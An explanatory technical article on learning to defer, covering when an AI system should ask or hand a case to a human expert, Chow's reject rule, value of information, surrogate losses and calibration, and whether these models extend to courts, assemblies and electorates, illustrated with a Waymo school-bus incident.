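# Learning to defer: when an AI should hand a decision to people, and whether the models extend to collective bodies

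## When it pays an AI to ask a person

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems that can either decide a case themselves or pass it to an expert. In this literature, an expert is any person, group or other model that can take the case. The aim is to pass on only the cases where the help is useful enough to justify asking. The expert is usually a doctor, a content moderator or a larger model. Whether the same reasoning applies to a court, a citizens' assembly or a whole electorate is a separate question.

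On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo vehicle with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the car drove past it. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over such violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

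The car in Austin could have acted alone, as Waymo's cars do in the vast majority of unusual situations, according to its *Fleet response* (2024). Instead, it made a query, a request for information or judgment that still lets the machine decide for itself. Waymo compares this to phoning a friend. In deferral, someone else takes over the decision. For Waymo, that happens when roadside staff retrieve a stopped car manually.

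Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the remote workers' replies as advice that the driving system can use or reject, so the decision formally stayed with the Austin car throughout. But when a machine simply follows the answer to its query, the result is the same as if it had deferred, even when the answer is wrong.

### Three lines of research

Work on selective prediction goes back to C.K. Chow's 1950s study of error and rejection rates. A selective predictor answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains. *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of human-machine decision systems by Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), sets out a standard scheme in which the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and an amount fixed in advance for an abstention. Without a penalty for abstaining, a system could avoid all penalties by never answering. The scheme doesn't include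 who handles the cases the system leaves unanswered, or how well they do. Punzi and colleagues point out that a person may find the same cases just as hard.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gave learning to defer its name and included in its model the person who takes over the decision. Its example is a program for detecting melanoma that does badly on tumours without pigment. A selective predictor would abstain on those tumours, but if the doctor who takes over is even worse at spotting them, it is better to use the program's uncertain prediction. Similarly, if the doctor's judgments are biased against some group of patients, a less biased program should defer on fewer of that group's cases.

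Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty for abstaining with the expert's error on each case, plus an optional penalty for deferring. If the expert's expected error is the same on every case, the new objective reduces to the old one. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) likewise treats abstention as deferral to a single expert with a constant penalty.

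Research on mixed-initiative interaction, in which either the person or the machine can take the lead, started from the design of user interfaces. The magazine feature *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* described each side contributing what it does best at the most suitable moment. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) presented an early example, an email scheduling assistant called LookOut. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting, it did nothing, asked the user, or drafted the appointment without asking. Horvitz counted the annoyance of a needless question among the drawbacks. If the user didn't reply in time, the question disappeared.

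### The basic rule

These approaches are based on a comparison of expected losses. The machine should defer when the expected loss from its own errors exceeds the expected loss from the expert's errors plus the query cost, which is the money, attention and time that asking takes.

Suppose a wrong decision costs $100, asking a person costs $10, and the person is right 95% of the time. (Minutes would work as well as dollars, as long as both amounts use the same unit.) Handing the case over then costs $15 on average, with $10 for asking and $5 for the person's mistakes. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right, acting alone costs $20 on average, so it should ask. At 90%, acting alone costs $10, so it should go ahead. The two options cost the same at 85%, and the AI should ask whenever its chance of being right is below that.

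In symbols, let *L* be the cost of an error, *p* the machine's chance of being right, *q* the person's and *c* the query cost. The machine should defer when

$$L(1-p) > L(1-q) + c, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p < q - \frac{c}{L}.$$

When the machine's chance of being right is between 85% and 95%, the person would do better, but the machine should still act alone because the improvement isn't worth the interruption. Higher stakes narrow that range. If an error costs 1,000, the break-even point rises from 85% to 94%. If an error costs only 20, the point falls to 45%, so the machine should never ask about a yes-or-no question, because even a coin toss is right half the time.

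The expert's skill moves the break-even point just as much. At the original costs, if the doctor in the melanoma example is right about unpigmented tumours only 60% of the time, the machine should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 50%. A program that gets 70% of these cases right should keep them, even though it gets 30% wrong. Whether to ask therefore depends on how the machine's doubt compares with the expert's likely error on the same case, not on the machine's doubt alone.

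To apply any of this, a machine needs a decent estimate of its own chance of being right. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence on a thousand cases gets about 900 of them right. A model that reports the same confidence but gets only 800 right will keep those cases at an average cost of 20 each, when passing them on would have cost 15. Punzi and colleagues note that classical training methods ignore calibration and can produce overconfident models. The estimate of the person's accuracy can also be wrong, and one wrong "No" in Austin is not enough to show how reliable the remote workers usually are.

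Both *p* and *q* also require a ground truth, a correct answer that exists independently of what the expert says. There was one in Austin, where the bus's signals were either on or off, and video shows that the worker got it wrong. The standard deferral models also rely on a ground truth. Their training data contain the true label for each case alongside the expert's answer, and the expert's error is the difference between the two.

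### What an answer is worth

The basic rule fits deferral, where the expert's answer takes effect as it stands. For queries, researchers use a broader measure, the value of information: how much better the decision is expected to turn out with the answer than without it, before subtracting the query cost. More exactly, it is the expected utility of the best choice after the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the expected utility of the best choice now:

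$$\text{VoI} = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid y] \; - \; \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Here *y* stands for each answer the expert might give, *a* for each available action, and *U* measures how good the outcome is. The machine should ask when the result exceeds *c*. The idea comes from 1960s decision theory. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents with incomplete instructions, such as a request to book a flight to London that leaves out the budget and the departure time.

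In the earlier example, a machine is 80% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the person is right 95% of the time whichever answer is true. If the machine acts now, its expected loss is 20. If it asks, the person will agree 77% of the time, and the machine's chance of error then drops to just over 1%. The person will disagree the other 23% of the time. The machine then does best to switch to no, and it will be wrong about 17% of the time. Averaged over both replies, the expected loss from error is 5, which is 15 less than if the machine acts now. Asking itself carries a loss of only 10, so the machine should ask.

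If the machine is instead 97% sure the answer is yes, a "no" from the person lowers its confidence to about 63%. That is still above half, so it sticks with yes. Since neither reply would change its decision, the value of information is zero, and the question isn't worth asking even if it takes very little effort.

In an example this simple, the value of information gives the same 85% threshold as the basic rule. The two differ when the expert's errors follow a pattern. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, imagine a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecast may be well worth the fee to a system that can subtract the bias, even if it isn't worth buying for a system that must use it unchanged. On four test streams, their method for learning such corrections had a lower total cost, fees included,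 than seven methods that used the purchased answers unchanged.

The formula gives an upper limit on the value of asking a person. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the loss it could prevent if used optimally, and warns that people may misinterpret advice from an AI. An AI can also misinterpret advice from people.

An AI must also estimate the value of a person's answer before receiving it. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) describes a method that fits three statistical models. One predicts the true answer from the case, another predicts what the person will say, and a third predicts the true answer from both the case and the person's reply. The system uses these models to estimate the expected utility with and without a query, and it asks when querying has the higher expected utility.

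### When the expert is a collective body

A collective body is a group that reaches one verdict by a set procedure. In a citizens' assembly, for example, residents chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and vote on recommendations. In a court, the body is a jury or a bench of judges. In a referendum, it is the whole electorate, and the procedure is a count of votes.

Consulting a collective body differs from having several experts available. Punzi and colleagues describe systems that pick one person or a subset of people from a pool for each case, and the designer decides whom to ask. An assembly or a court has its own rules about who sits and how members' views combine, and whoever consults it gets the verdict those rules produce.

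Content moderation, the running example in Punzi and colleagues' survey, suggests why an AI might consult a collective body. A human moderator can judge whether a message breaks a forum's rule against hate speech. But the guidelines are often vague and change frequently, and some of the hard cases are disputes about what the rule should be. Those disputes seem better suited to an assembly or a vote than to a single moderator.

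Nothing in the algebra stops *q* and *c* from standing for a court's accuracy and a court's costs. The basic rule does make four assumptions, though, and bodies like these put each of them under strain:

1. **Does a ground truth exist?** The rule compares two chances of being right. For the school bus, anyone can check the video. If a country votes on whether to permit assisted dying, what would it mean for the voters to be right 95% of the time?

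2. **Is the query cost small and fixed?** The worked example charges 10 for every question, however many the machine asks. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, and a few months earlier a power cut had shown what happens when many cars ask at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) recounts how dark traffic lights across San Francisco set off a spike in confirmation requests, a backlog and late replies that added to the congestion. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats a related problem, in which several tasks share one person's limited attention. What number should stand for *c* when the question goes to an entire electorate, and who pays it?

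3. **Does the answer come quickly?** Waymo gives a median one-way connection time of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, before any time the worker takes to think. Even so, the scene around a car can change while it waits, sometimes enough to settle the matter. The formula for the value of information has no clock in it: the actions available after the answer are the ones available now. How much is a verdict worth if it arrives after some of those actions have gone?

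4. **Are many past answers available to learn from?** The figure of 95% has to come from somewhere, and so do the statistical models that Wilder and colleagues fit. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), theoretical work on deferral generally presupposes that the labels and expert costs needed for training are given, or that researchers can collect them without a budget limit. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling data from many decision-makers when one person's record is too thin. What could anyone pool for an assembly that has met once, on one question?

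## Decision theory: abstaining, interrupting and the value of an answer

In 1957 C.K. Chow derived a rule for when a machine should abstain from identifying a printed character (paper reprinted in Agrawala 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*). The rule was for machines that read magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise distort the signal, so the machine sometimes can't tell one character from another. It can then reject the character and leave it for a rescan or a human inspector.

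### Chow's rule

Let $W_e$ be the cost of an error, $W_r$ the cost of a reject and $W_c$ the cost of a correct reading, which is usually zero. Let *m* be the probability of the likeliest character, given the signal. Reading the character costs $W_c m + W_e(1-m)$ on average. Rejecting it costs $W_r$ whatever the character is. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

$$1-m > t, \quad \text{where} \quad t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}.$$

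If an error carries a loss of 100, a reject a loss of 15 and a correct reading no loss, *t* is 0.15 and the machine should reject whenever its confidence is below 85%. The break-even point is the same as in the earlier example of asking a person, where the loss of 15 consisted of 10 for the question and 5 for the person's mistakes.

Chow returned to the subject in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala also reprinted. When the machine rejects a doubtful character, it often discards a correct reading. Characters right at the threshold have a probability *t* of being wrong, so each extra reject there removes only *t* errors on average. At a threshold of 0.1, avoiding one more error takes about ten more rejects, nine of which the machine would have read correctly. Lowering the threshold increases the number of rejects needed to avoid each further error. In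 one of Chow's examples, the signals from two characters overlap, and inside the overlap the machine's best guess is right only two times in three. If the machine reads everything, it gets one character in eight wrong, and to avoid all of those errors it has to reject the three in eight that fall in the overlap.

The same relationship lets an engineer calculate the error rate from the number of rejects at each threshold, without checking any readings. Chow saw this as a practical advantage, because finding errors in a large test set usually took human inspection. But the calculation depends on the machine's probabilities being correct. In a follow-up, Fukunaga and Kessell found that it underestimates the error rate when the probabilities come from a limited sample.

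According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects once the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class did better on remote-sensing images. That makes sense if a system is overconfident about only some classes, because it needs a stricter threshold for those classes than for the others.

### The risk-coverage curve

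Chow's rule requires the losses from errors and rejections to be measured in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that this can be difficult. A hospital, for example, would have to decide how many hours of a doctor's time equal one missed tumour.

Selective prediction offers a way around the problem. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is their error rate if all errors count the same. The designer can set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that both versions have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system should pick the answer with the lowest expected loss, give it if that loss is below a threshold, and abstain if it is above.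 It may have to choose at random when the loss is exactly at the threshold. The costs fix the threshold in Chow's version, but in the other two it also depends on the mix of cases.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on answered cases against coverage. Chow's 1970 paper includes formulas for two equally common classes whose signals follow bell curves of the same width. If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the formulas give these figures:

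| Minimum confidence to answer | Cases answered | Error rate on answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (answer everything) | 100% | 15.9% |
| 60% | 90% | 12.7% |
| 70% | 80% | 9.7% |
| 80% | 67% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 48% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 33% | 2.1% |

The system would get 84% of cases right if it answered them all, but it has to leave more than half unanswered to get its error rate below 4%.

The curve slopes this way because the system abstains first on the cases it is most likely to get wrong. Its confidence score only has to rank the cases correctly for this to happen. A system that reports 99% when its real chance of being right is 80%, and 90% when its real chance is 60%, has the same curve as it would if it reported the real chances. But applying Chow's rule to its reported confidence would still go badly wrong. A score unrelated to the errors gives a flat line, because the system then abstains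 at random.

Researchers often compare systems by the area under the curve. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected error rate on answered cases when the coverage is picked at random. It's a reasonable summary if nobody knows yet how many cases people can take on. If a hospital knows its doctors can review 10% of scans, only the point at 90% coverage matters.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

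Chow's machine stops processing a character after rejecting it. LookOut, Horvitz's email scheduling assistant, could ask the user a question and then continue. It used a text classifier to estimate whether the user wanted to schedule something. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

Suppose that opening a draft appointment is worth 10 if the user wants one and −10 if not. Asking first is worth 6 if the user wants the appointment, because the question is a small nuisance, and −1 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utilities are:

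$$\begin{aligned} \text{act:} \quad & 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10 \\ \text{ask:} \quad & 6p - (1-p) = 7p - 1 \\ \text{do nothing:} \quad & 0 \end{aligned}$$

LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 1/7 (about 0.14), ask when *p* is between 1/7 and 9/13 (about 0.69), and act when *p* is higher. If it couldn't ask, it should do nothing below 0.5 and act above. Asking helps most near 0.5, where acting and doing nothing are both worth about 0 and asking is worth 2.5.

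The thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz gives the example of someone focused on another task, whom an unwanted window would disrupt more. If that raises the penalty for an unwanted appointment from 10 to 30, and for a needless question from 1 to 4, LookOut should do nothing below a probability of 0.4 and act only above about 0.87. A user in a hurry has more to lose when LookOut fails to help, which lowers the threshold for stepping in.

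LookOut also had ways of making its mistakes less disruptive. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. It waited longer before interrupting someone reading a long message, based on measurements of how long users read before turning to the calendar. Users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that anyone who picks a threshold is implicitly picking utilities too.

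### Why free information never hurts

The 6 and the −1 combine the value of the answer with the trouble of getting it. At *p* = 0.5, a truthful answer that took no effort to get would give LookOut an outcome worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. Without the answer, the expected value is 0, so the value of information is 5. The trouble of asking subtracts 4 if the user wants the appointment and 1 if not, or 2.5 on average, which leaves the 2.5 above.

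Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing answers in "Information Value Theory" (1966). His example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. In millions of dollars, the company's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. Without further information, the company should bid $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000.

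Resolving a large uncertainty can be worth very little. The cost of the job is very uncertain, but learning it exactly in advance would add only about $10,000, because the company would still have to guess how low to bid. Learning the lowest rival bid would add about $281,000, since the company could then bid just below it or stay out. Learning both would add about $302,000, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

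In 1967 the statistician I.J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers expected utility. In the notation of the value-of-information formula, where *y* is an answer and *a* an action, the proof comes down to one inequality:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y P(y)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y] \;=\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

On the right, the agent picks one action whatever the answer. On the left, it hears the answer before picking the best action. It can still pick the action it would have chosen without the answer, so it can't expect to do worse. It expects to do strictly better if some possible answer would make it switch to a better action.

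The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that are more averse to risk can have reason to turn down free evidence. Buchak, in *Instrumental Rationality, Epistemic Rationality, and Evidence-Gathering*, describes cases where the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the possible gain from looking.

Good's result also requires that asking doesn't change the facts that determine whether an action succeeds. Asking a remote worker about a school bus has no effect on the bus's lights. A referendum can fail this condition, because the campaign can change what voters want and therefore how well they will receive a policy.

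### When the answer is binding

The proof depends on the agent being free to ignore the answer. In the formula, that freedom is the "max" on the left, which lets the agent choose among all its actions after every reply. A binding verdict takes the choice away. If $a_y$ is the action that verdict *y* requires, the value of asking becomes

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\mathbb{E}[U(a_y)\mid y] \; - \; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)],$$

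and this can be negative, so Good's theorem doesn't cover it.

The machine in the earlier example is 97% sure that the answer to a question is yes, and the person it can ask is right 95% of the time. An error carries a loss of 100, and asking now adds no loss. If the reply is only advice, the machine will stay with yes whatever the person says, so its expected loss is 3 whether or not it asks. If the reply is binding, asking raises the expected loss to 5.

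If *L* is the loss from an error, and *p* and *q* are the machine's and the person's chances of being right, a binding reply in this simple case is worth $L(q-p)$. Advice is worth the same amount or zero, whichever is larger. For a machine that is only 80% sure, both are worth 15, because it would have followed the reply anyway. Having to comply lowers the value of a reply only when the machine would otherwise have overruled it.

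A machine that chooses which cases to refer can avoid these losses by keeping the cases where the person is likely to do worse. It has to choose before it sees the verdict, so it can't follow only a court's more reliable rulings. A machine that must refer every case can't even choose which cases to keep. There may be reasons to obey a court or an electorate that concern authority rather than accuracy, but Good's theorem doesn't apply to them.

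### When the stakes vary

Engineers often tune a confidence threshold on one set of cases and then use it on another. A threshold chosen to meet a target error rate can miss that target simply because the new cases are harder. In the table above, a minimum confidence of 80% gives an error rate of 6.8% with 67% of cases answered. If the centres of the two bell curves are moved to one standard deviation apart, the same threshold gives an error rate of 13.6% with only 22% answered, even though the system is perfectly calibrated on both tasks. If the costs of errors and rejects haven't changed, 80% may still be the right threshold despite the higher error rate.

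When penalties vary from case to case, a single confidence threshold may not work. Chow's 1957 paper allowed for unequal errors, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a 9. Suppose a machine is 90% sure in each of two cases that a character is a 4, and the penalty for rejecting it is 5. In the first case, the remaining 10% is the chance of a 9, and the penalty for that mistake is 100. Reading the character as a 4 then has an average penalty of 10, so the machine should reject it. In the second, the remaining 10% is the chance of an asterisk, and the penalty for that mistake is 20. The average penalty is then 2, so the machine should read the character as a 4.

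Suppose a content moderation system is 95% sure of its decision on each of 100 messages, and passing one to a moderator costs 10 in total. Ninety are possible spam, where a mistake costs 20. Ten are possible threats of violence, where a mistake costs 1,000. If the system decides every message itself, the cost is 590 on average. Passing them all on costs 1,000, and passing on only the possible threats costs 190. A confidence threshold can't separate the two groups, because the system is equally confident about both. A threshold tuned on spam alone would be 50%, and the system would decide all ten possible threats itself. A threshold tuned on threats alone would be 99%, and the system would pass on all the possible spam too.

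The remedy is to compare expected losses in each case. The system should hand over case *x* when $L(x)\,(1-p(x)) > c(x)$, where each term can vary by case. Horvitz's thresholds work this way because they change with the utilities. Mao likewise studies deferral with costs that depend on the case and on the true label. Mao recounts that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that, even when the cost of abstaining is constant, confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the best possible one. They proposed training a separate function to decide when to abstain.

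All of this assumes that someone can assign a number to $L(x)$. For a misread cheque, the bank can use the amount. But people who disagree about whether a message is hate speech may also disagree about how much harm would come from leaving it up or taking it down.

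## Proofs about learning when to defer to one expert

A hospital that wants a program to pass some chest X-rays to a radiologist can train it on old cases. Each record holds the X-ray *x*, the true answer *y* and the radiologist's answer *m*. (In the formula for the value of information, *y* was the expert's reply, but from here on it is the true answer.) The program learns two functions from these records, a classifier *h* and a rejector *r*. The classifier gives an answer, which the system uses when *r*(*x*) = 0. When *r*(*x*) = 1, the system defers to the radiologist.

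### The system loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned the loss that Madras and colleagues had proposed for the whole system into a simple count of errors. With a query cost *c*, this system loss is

$$L(h,r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0] \;+\; (\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c)\;\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big],$$

where **1**[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. An error costs 1, so *c* is the query cost as a fraction of the cost of an error. The best possible classifier picks the likeliest answer, and the best possible rejector defers when

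$$1-\max_k P(y=k\mid x) \;\ge\; P(m\neq y\mid x) + c.$$

This is the basic rule again, except that the two chances of error now depend on the case. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states it for any classifier already in place, good or bad. The classifier should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least *c*.

The radiologist may have information that the program isn't given, such as the patient's history. The rule reflects that information only through the radiologist's record on cases where the program received similar inputs.

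### Why training for accuracy alone goes wrong

An obvious way to build such a system is to train the classifier to be as accurate as possible, estimate how often the expert is right on each kind of case, and defer wherever the expert does better. This can go badly wrong if the classifier is too simple to learn everything. Suppose 60 of every 100 cases are common and 40 are rare, and the program can learn only one of two rules:

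| | Common cases right (of 60) | Rare cases right (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 57 | 20 | 77 |
| Rule B | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| Expert | 54 | 28 | 82 |

Training for accuracy picks rule A. The system then keeps the common cases and defers the rare ones, and gets 57 + 28 = 85 right. With rule B, it would keep the rare cases and defer the common ones, and get 54 + 38 = 92 right. Rule B is less accurate on its own but gives better results with the expert, who handles the common cases, where it is weak. The system defers 60 cases with rule B instead of 40, but rule B stays ahead until the penalty for deferring a case reaches a quarter of the penalty for an error.

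Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric version of this example, in which the classifier can only separate the data with a straight line. In their 200 simulations with linear models, training the classifier and rejector together made the system 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than training them separately.

Deferral can also make a system less fair than either the program or the person alone. In another of Mozannar and Sontag's tests, a program and a simulated moderator screened tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The moderator was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The rates of wrongly flagged tweets in the two groups differed by 0.23 for the program and 0.03 for the moderator. When the system deferred by comparing separately trained confidence scores, the gap rose to 0.45. Mozannar and Sontag's own method didn't reduce the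 gap much. The system loss counts errors without regard to whom they affect, so a designer who wants to reduce the gap has to add a term or a constraint for it.

### Deferral as an extra class

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, each meant to lower the loss. The system loss can't guide these adjustments, because it only counts mistakes, and a small adjustment usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. Researchers therefore replace it with a surrogate loss, a function that is easier to minimise.

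Madras and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no decision to defer with a probability of deferring, which a network can adjust gradually. When Mozannar and Sontag adapted this method to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the system learned never to defer. The network's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss did not change, so deferring never appeared to help.

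Their own surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. If there are *K* possible answers, the network produces *K* + 1 scores. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them into shares that add up to 1. Let $s_y$ be the share of the true answer and $s_\perp$ the share of "defer". An ordinary classifier trains on the cross-entropy $-\log s_y$, which is small when the true answer has a large share. Mozannar and Sontag add a second cross-entropy term for the records where the expert was right:

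$$-\log s_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log s_\perp.$$

A large share for the true answer lowers the loss, and a large share for "defer" lowers it only if the expert was right. After training, the system defers whenever "defer" has the largest share.

Suppose 100 past X-rays look identical to the program. Pneumonia was present in 70 of them, and the radiologist was right about 90. The average loss on these records is

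$$-0.7\log s_{\text{yes}} - 0.3\log s_{\text{no}} - 0.9\log s_\perp.$$

It is lowest when the shares are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9. The shares must add up to 1, so dividing each number by their sum, 1.9, gives 0.37 for "yes", 0.16 for "no" and 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the program defers. This is the correct choice because the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the program's best guess only 70%. If the radiologist were right only 60% of the time, the sum would be 1.6 and the shares 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the program would correctly answer "yes" itself.

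### What consistency promises

The division shrinks all the shares by the same factor, so the largest share stays the largest. Mozannar and Sontag use this fact as the core of their proof that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that minimising it with enough data yields the best deferral rule.

The proof assumes a network flexible enough to give the ideal shares for every possible case. The program in the table could learn only rule A or rule B, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The 6.4-point gain in the linear simulations came from a variant of the consistent loss that dropped the first term on every record where the expert was right, so the classifier could concentrate on the expert's mistakes. The consistent loss itself only matched separate training. Verma and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that a loss reweighted this way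 is no longer consistent.

Theorists responded with realizable consistency, a guarantee for limited models. A surrogate has this property if, whenever some permitted classifier and rejector make no errors as a system, minimising the surrogate finds an error-free pair. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a task that a linear classifier and a linear rejector can solve perfectly together, and all the earlier methods they tried failed on it.

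The formula suggests why. On a record where the expert was right, Mozannar and Sontag's loss can't fall below about 1.39, which it reaches when the true answer and "defer" each have a share of one half. The network is therefore still under pressure to learn the answers to cases it is going to defer. Mozannar and colleagues put both shares inside one logarithm:

$$-2\log\big(s_y + \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,s_\perp\big).$$

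This loss can approach zero when either share approaches 1, so the network doesn't have to fit the cases that the expert handles. Its inventors couldn't establish whether it was also consistent in the original sense. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved that it is. They also described a family of losses, some of which keep both guarantees for more general costs. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts and to systems whose predictor is already trained.

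Realizable consistency applies only when a perfect system exists, though. If the loss includes a penalty for every query, a system can have zero loss only if it never asks, so realizable consistency can't be used to decide when an answer is worth the penalty. A guarantee about the minimum of a loss also doesn't ensure that training will reach it. Mozannar and colleagues proved, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, that no fast algorithm can reliably find a linear pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, even when a perfect linear pair exists. Their program finds the best linear pair exactly, but it works only on problems of moderate size.

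### Calibration and underfitting

A program trained with Mozannar and Sontag's loss can estimate the expert's accuracy from the share it assigns to "defer", $s_\perp$, using the formula $s_\perp/(1-s_\perp)$. In the X-ray example, this is 0.47 divided by 0.53, or about 0.9. But the network can assign "defer" a share above one half, and the formula then gives an estimate above 100%. Verma and Nalisnick found that this happened on 39.4% of test images in a CIFAR-10 simulation. Even after they capped the estimates at 100%, the estimates differed from the expert's real accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points.

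The system may still defer on the right cases, since that depends only on which share is largest. The exact values matter when someone wants to subtract a query cost from them or tell a doctor how much to trust the result. Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shares with a separate yes-or-no model for each class and another for whether the expert is right, each producing its own probability between 0 and 1. Their loss is also consistent, and it reduced the average calibration error to 3.0 points, but the class probabilities no longer have to add up to 1.

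*Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, showed that building a fixed cost *c* for querying the expert into Mozannar and Sontag's loss also adds *c* to the weight of every class. This does little harm with two classes. But suppose there are 100 classes, the cost is 0.1, the true answer is certain and the expert is always wrong. The ideal share of the true answer is then only 1.1/11, or 10%, and each wrong answer gets 0.9%. The true answer is still ahead, so the loss is still consistent, but a network learning from limited data can easily confuse such small shares. In tests on 100 classes of photographs, the classifier became less accurate even on its training images as the cost rose, which is known as underfitting.

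Narasimhan and colleagues propose training with the cost of deferring set to zero and adding it only when the system compares the classifier's chance of error with the expert's. They proved that the resulting system falls short of the best rule by no more than an amount that depends on how wrong its estimates of those two chances are. This method lets a hospital change the cost without retraining anything. An alternative is to freeze the classifier and train the rejector afterwards with the cost included.

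The extra class distorts training even without a query cost. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) calculated that a record counts double if the expert got it right, and that the effect grows with the number of experts. They keep the class probabilities and the expert's accuracy in separate outputs, so correcting one doesn't directly disturb the other.

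These repairs partly return the field to comparing two separate estimates, the approach that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. Whether to train the classifier with the expert in mind depends largely on the classifier. A small one may have to specialise, as in the table, and then such training helps. A large pretrained model may already handle both kinds of case, and retraining it can be too expensive. For large pretrained models, Soen and colleagues reweight the training cases towards those the model gets right, separately reweight them towards those the expert gets right, and defer where the expert's weighting gives a case much more weight. One form of their method reproduces the best rule exactly.

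### Asking without handing over

All of these losses assume that the expert's answer takes effect unchanged. A system that queries the expert can instead combine the answer with what it already knows. *Learning to Complement Humans* introduced a way to train the predictor and the query rule together, using the three statistical models of the truth, the person's reply and the truth given that reply. Training the models separately makes each one as accurate as possible. Joint training replaces the yes-or-no query decision with a probability of asking that rises smoothly with the estimated value of the answer. Where this probability is close to 1, errors in the machine's unaided prediction hardly affect the loss, so training concentrates on the cases the machine will handle alone.

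Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar tested joint training on galaxy photographs that volunteers had classified. It reduced the loss by 39% on average for the simplest model, but by only about 9% for models with an extra layer. For detecting breast cancer in tissue slides, with all errors counted equally, the average reduction was 4.5% for the simplest model and almost zero for the largest. The medical figures are less certain because only 127 slides had answers from the pathologists the system could consult. These results fit the idea that joint training helps most when the model can't learn the whole task.

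In a simpler version of the system, which didn't estimate the value of information, using the person's answer unchanged worked better than training a model to combine it with the machine's prediction. Combining them may add little when people are usually right.

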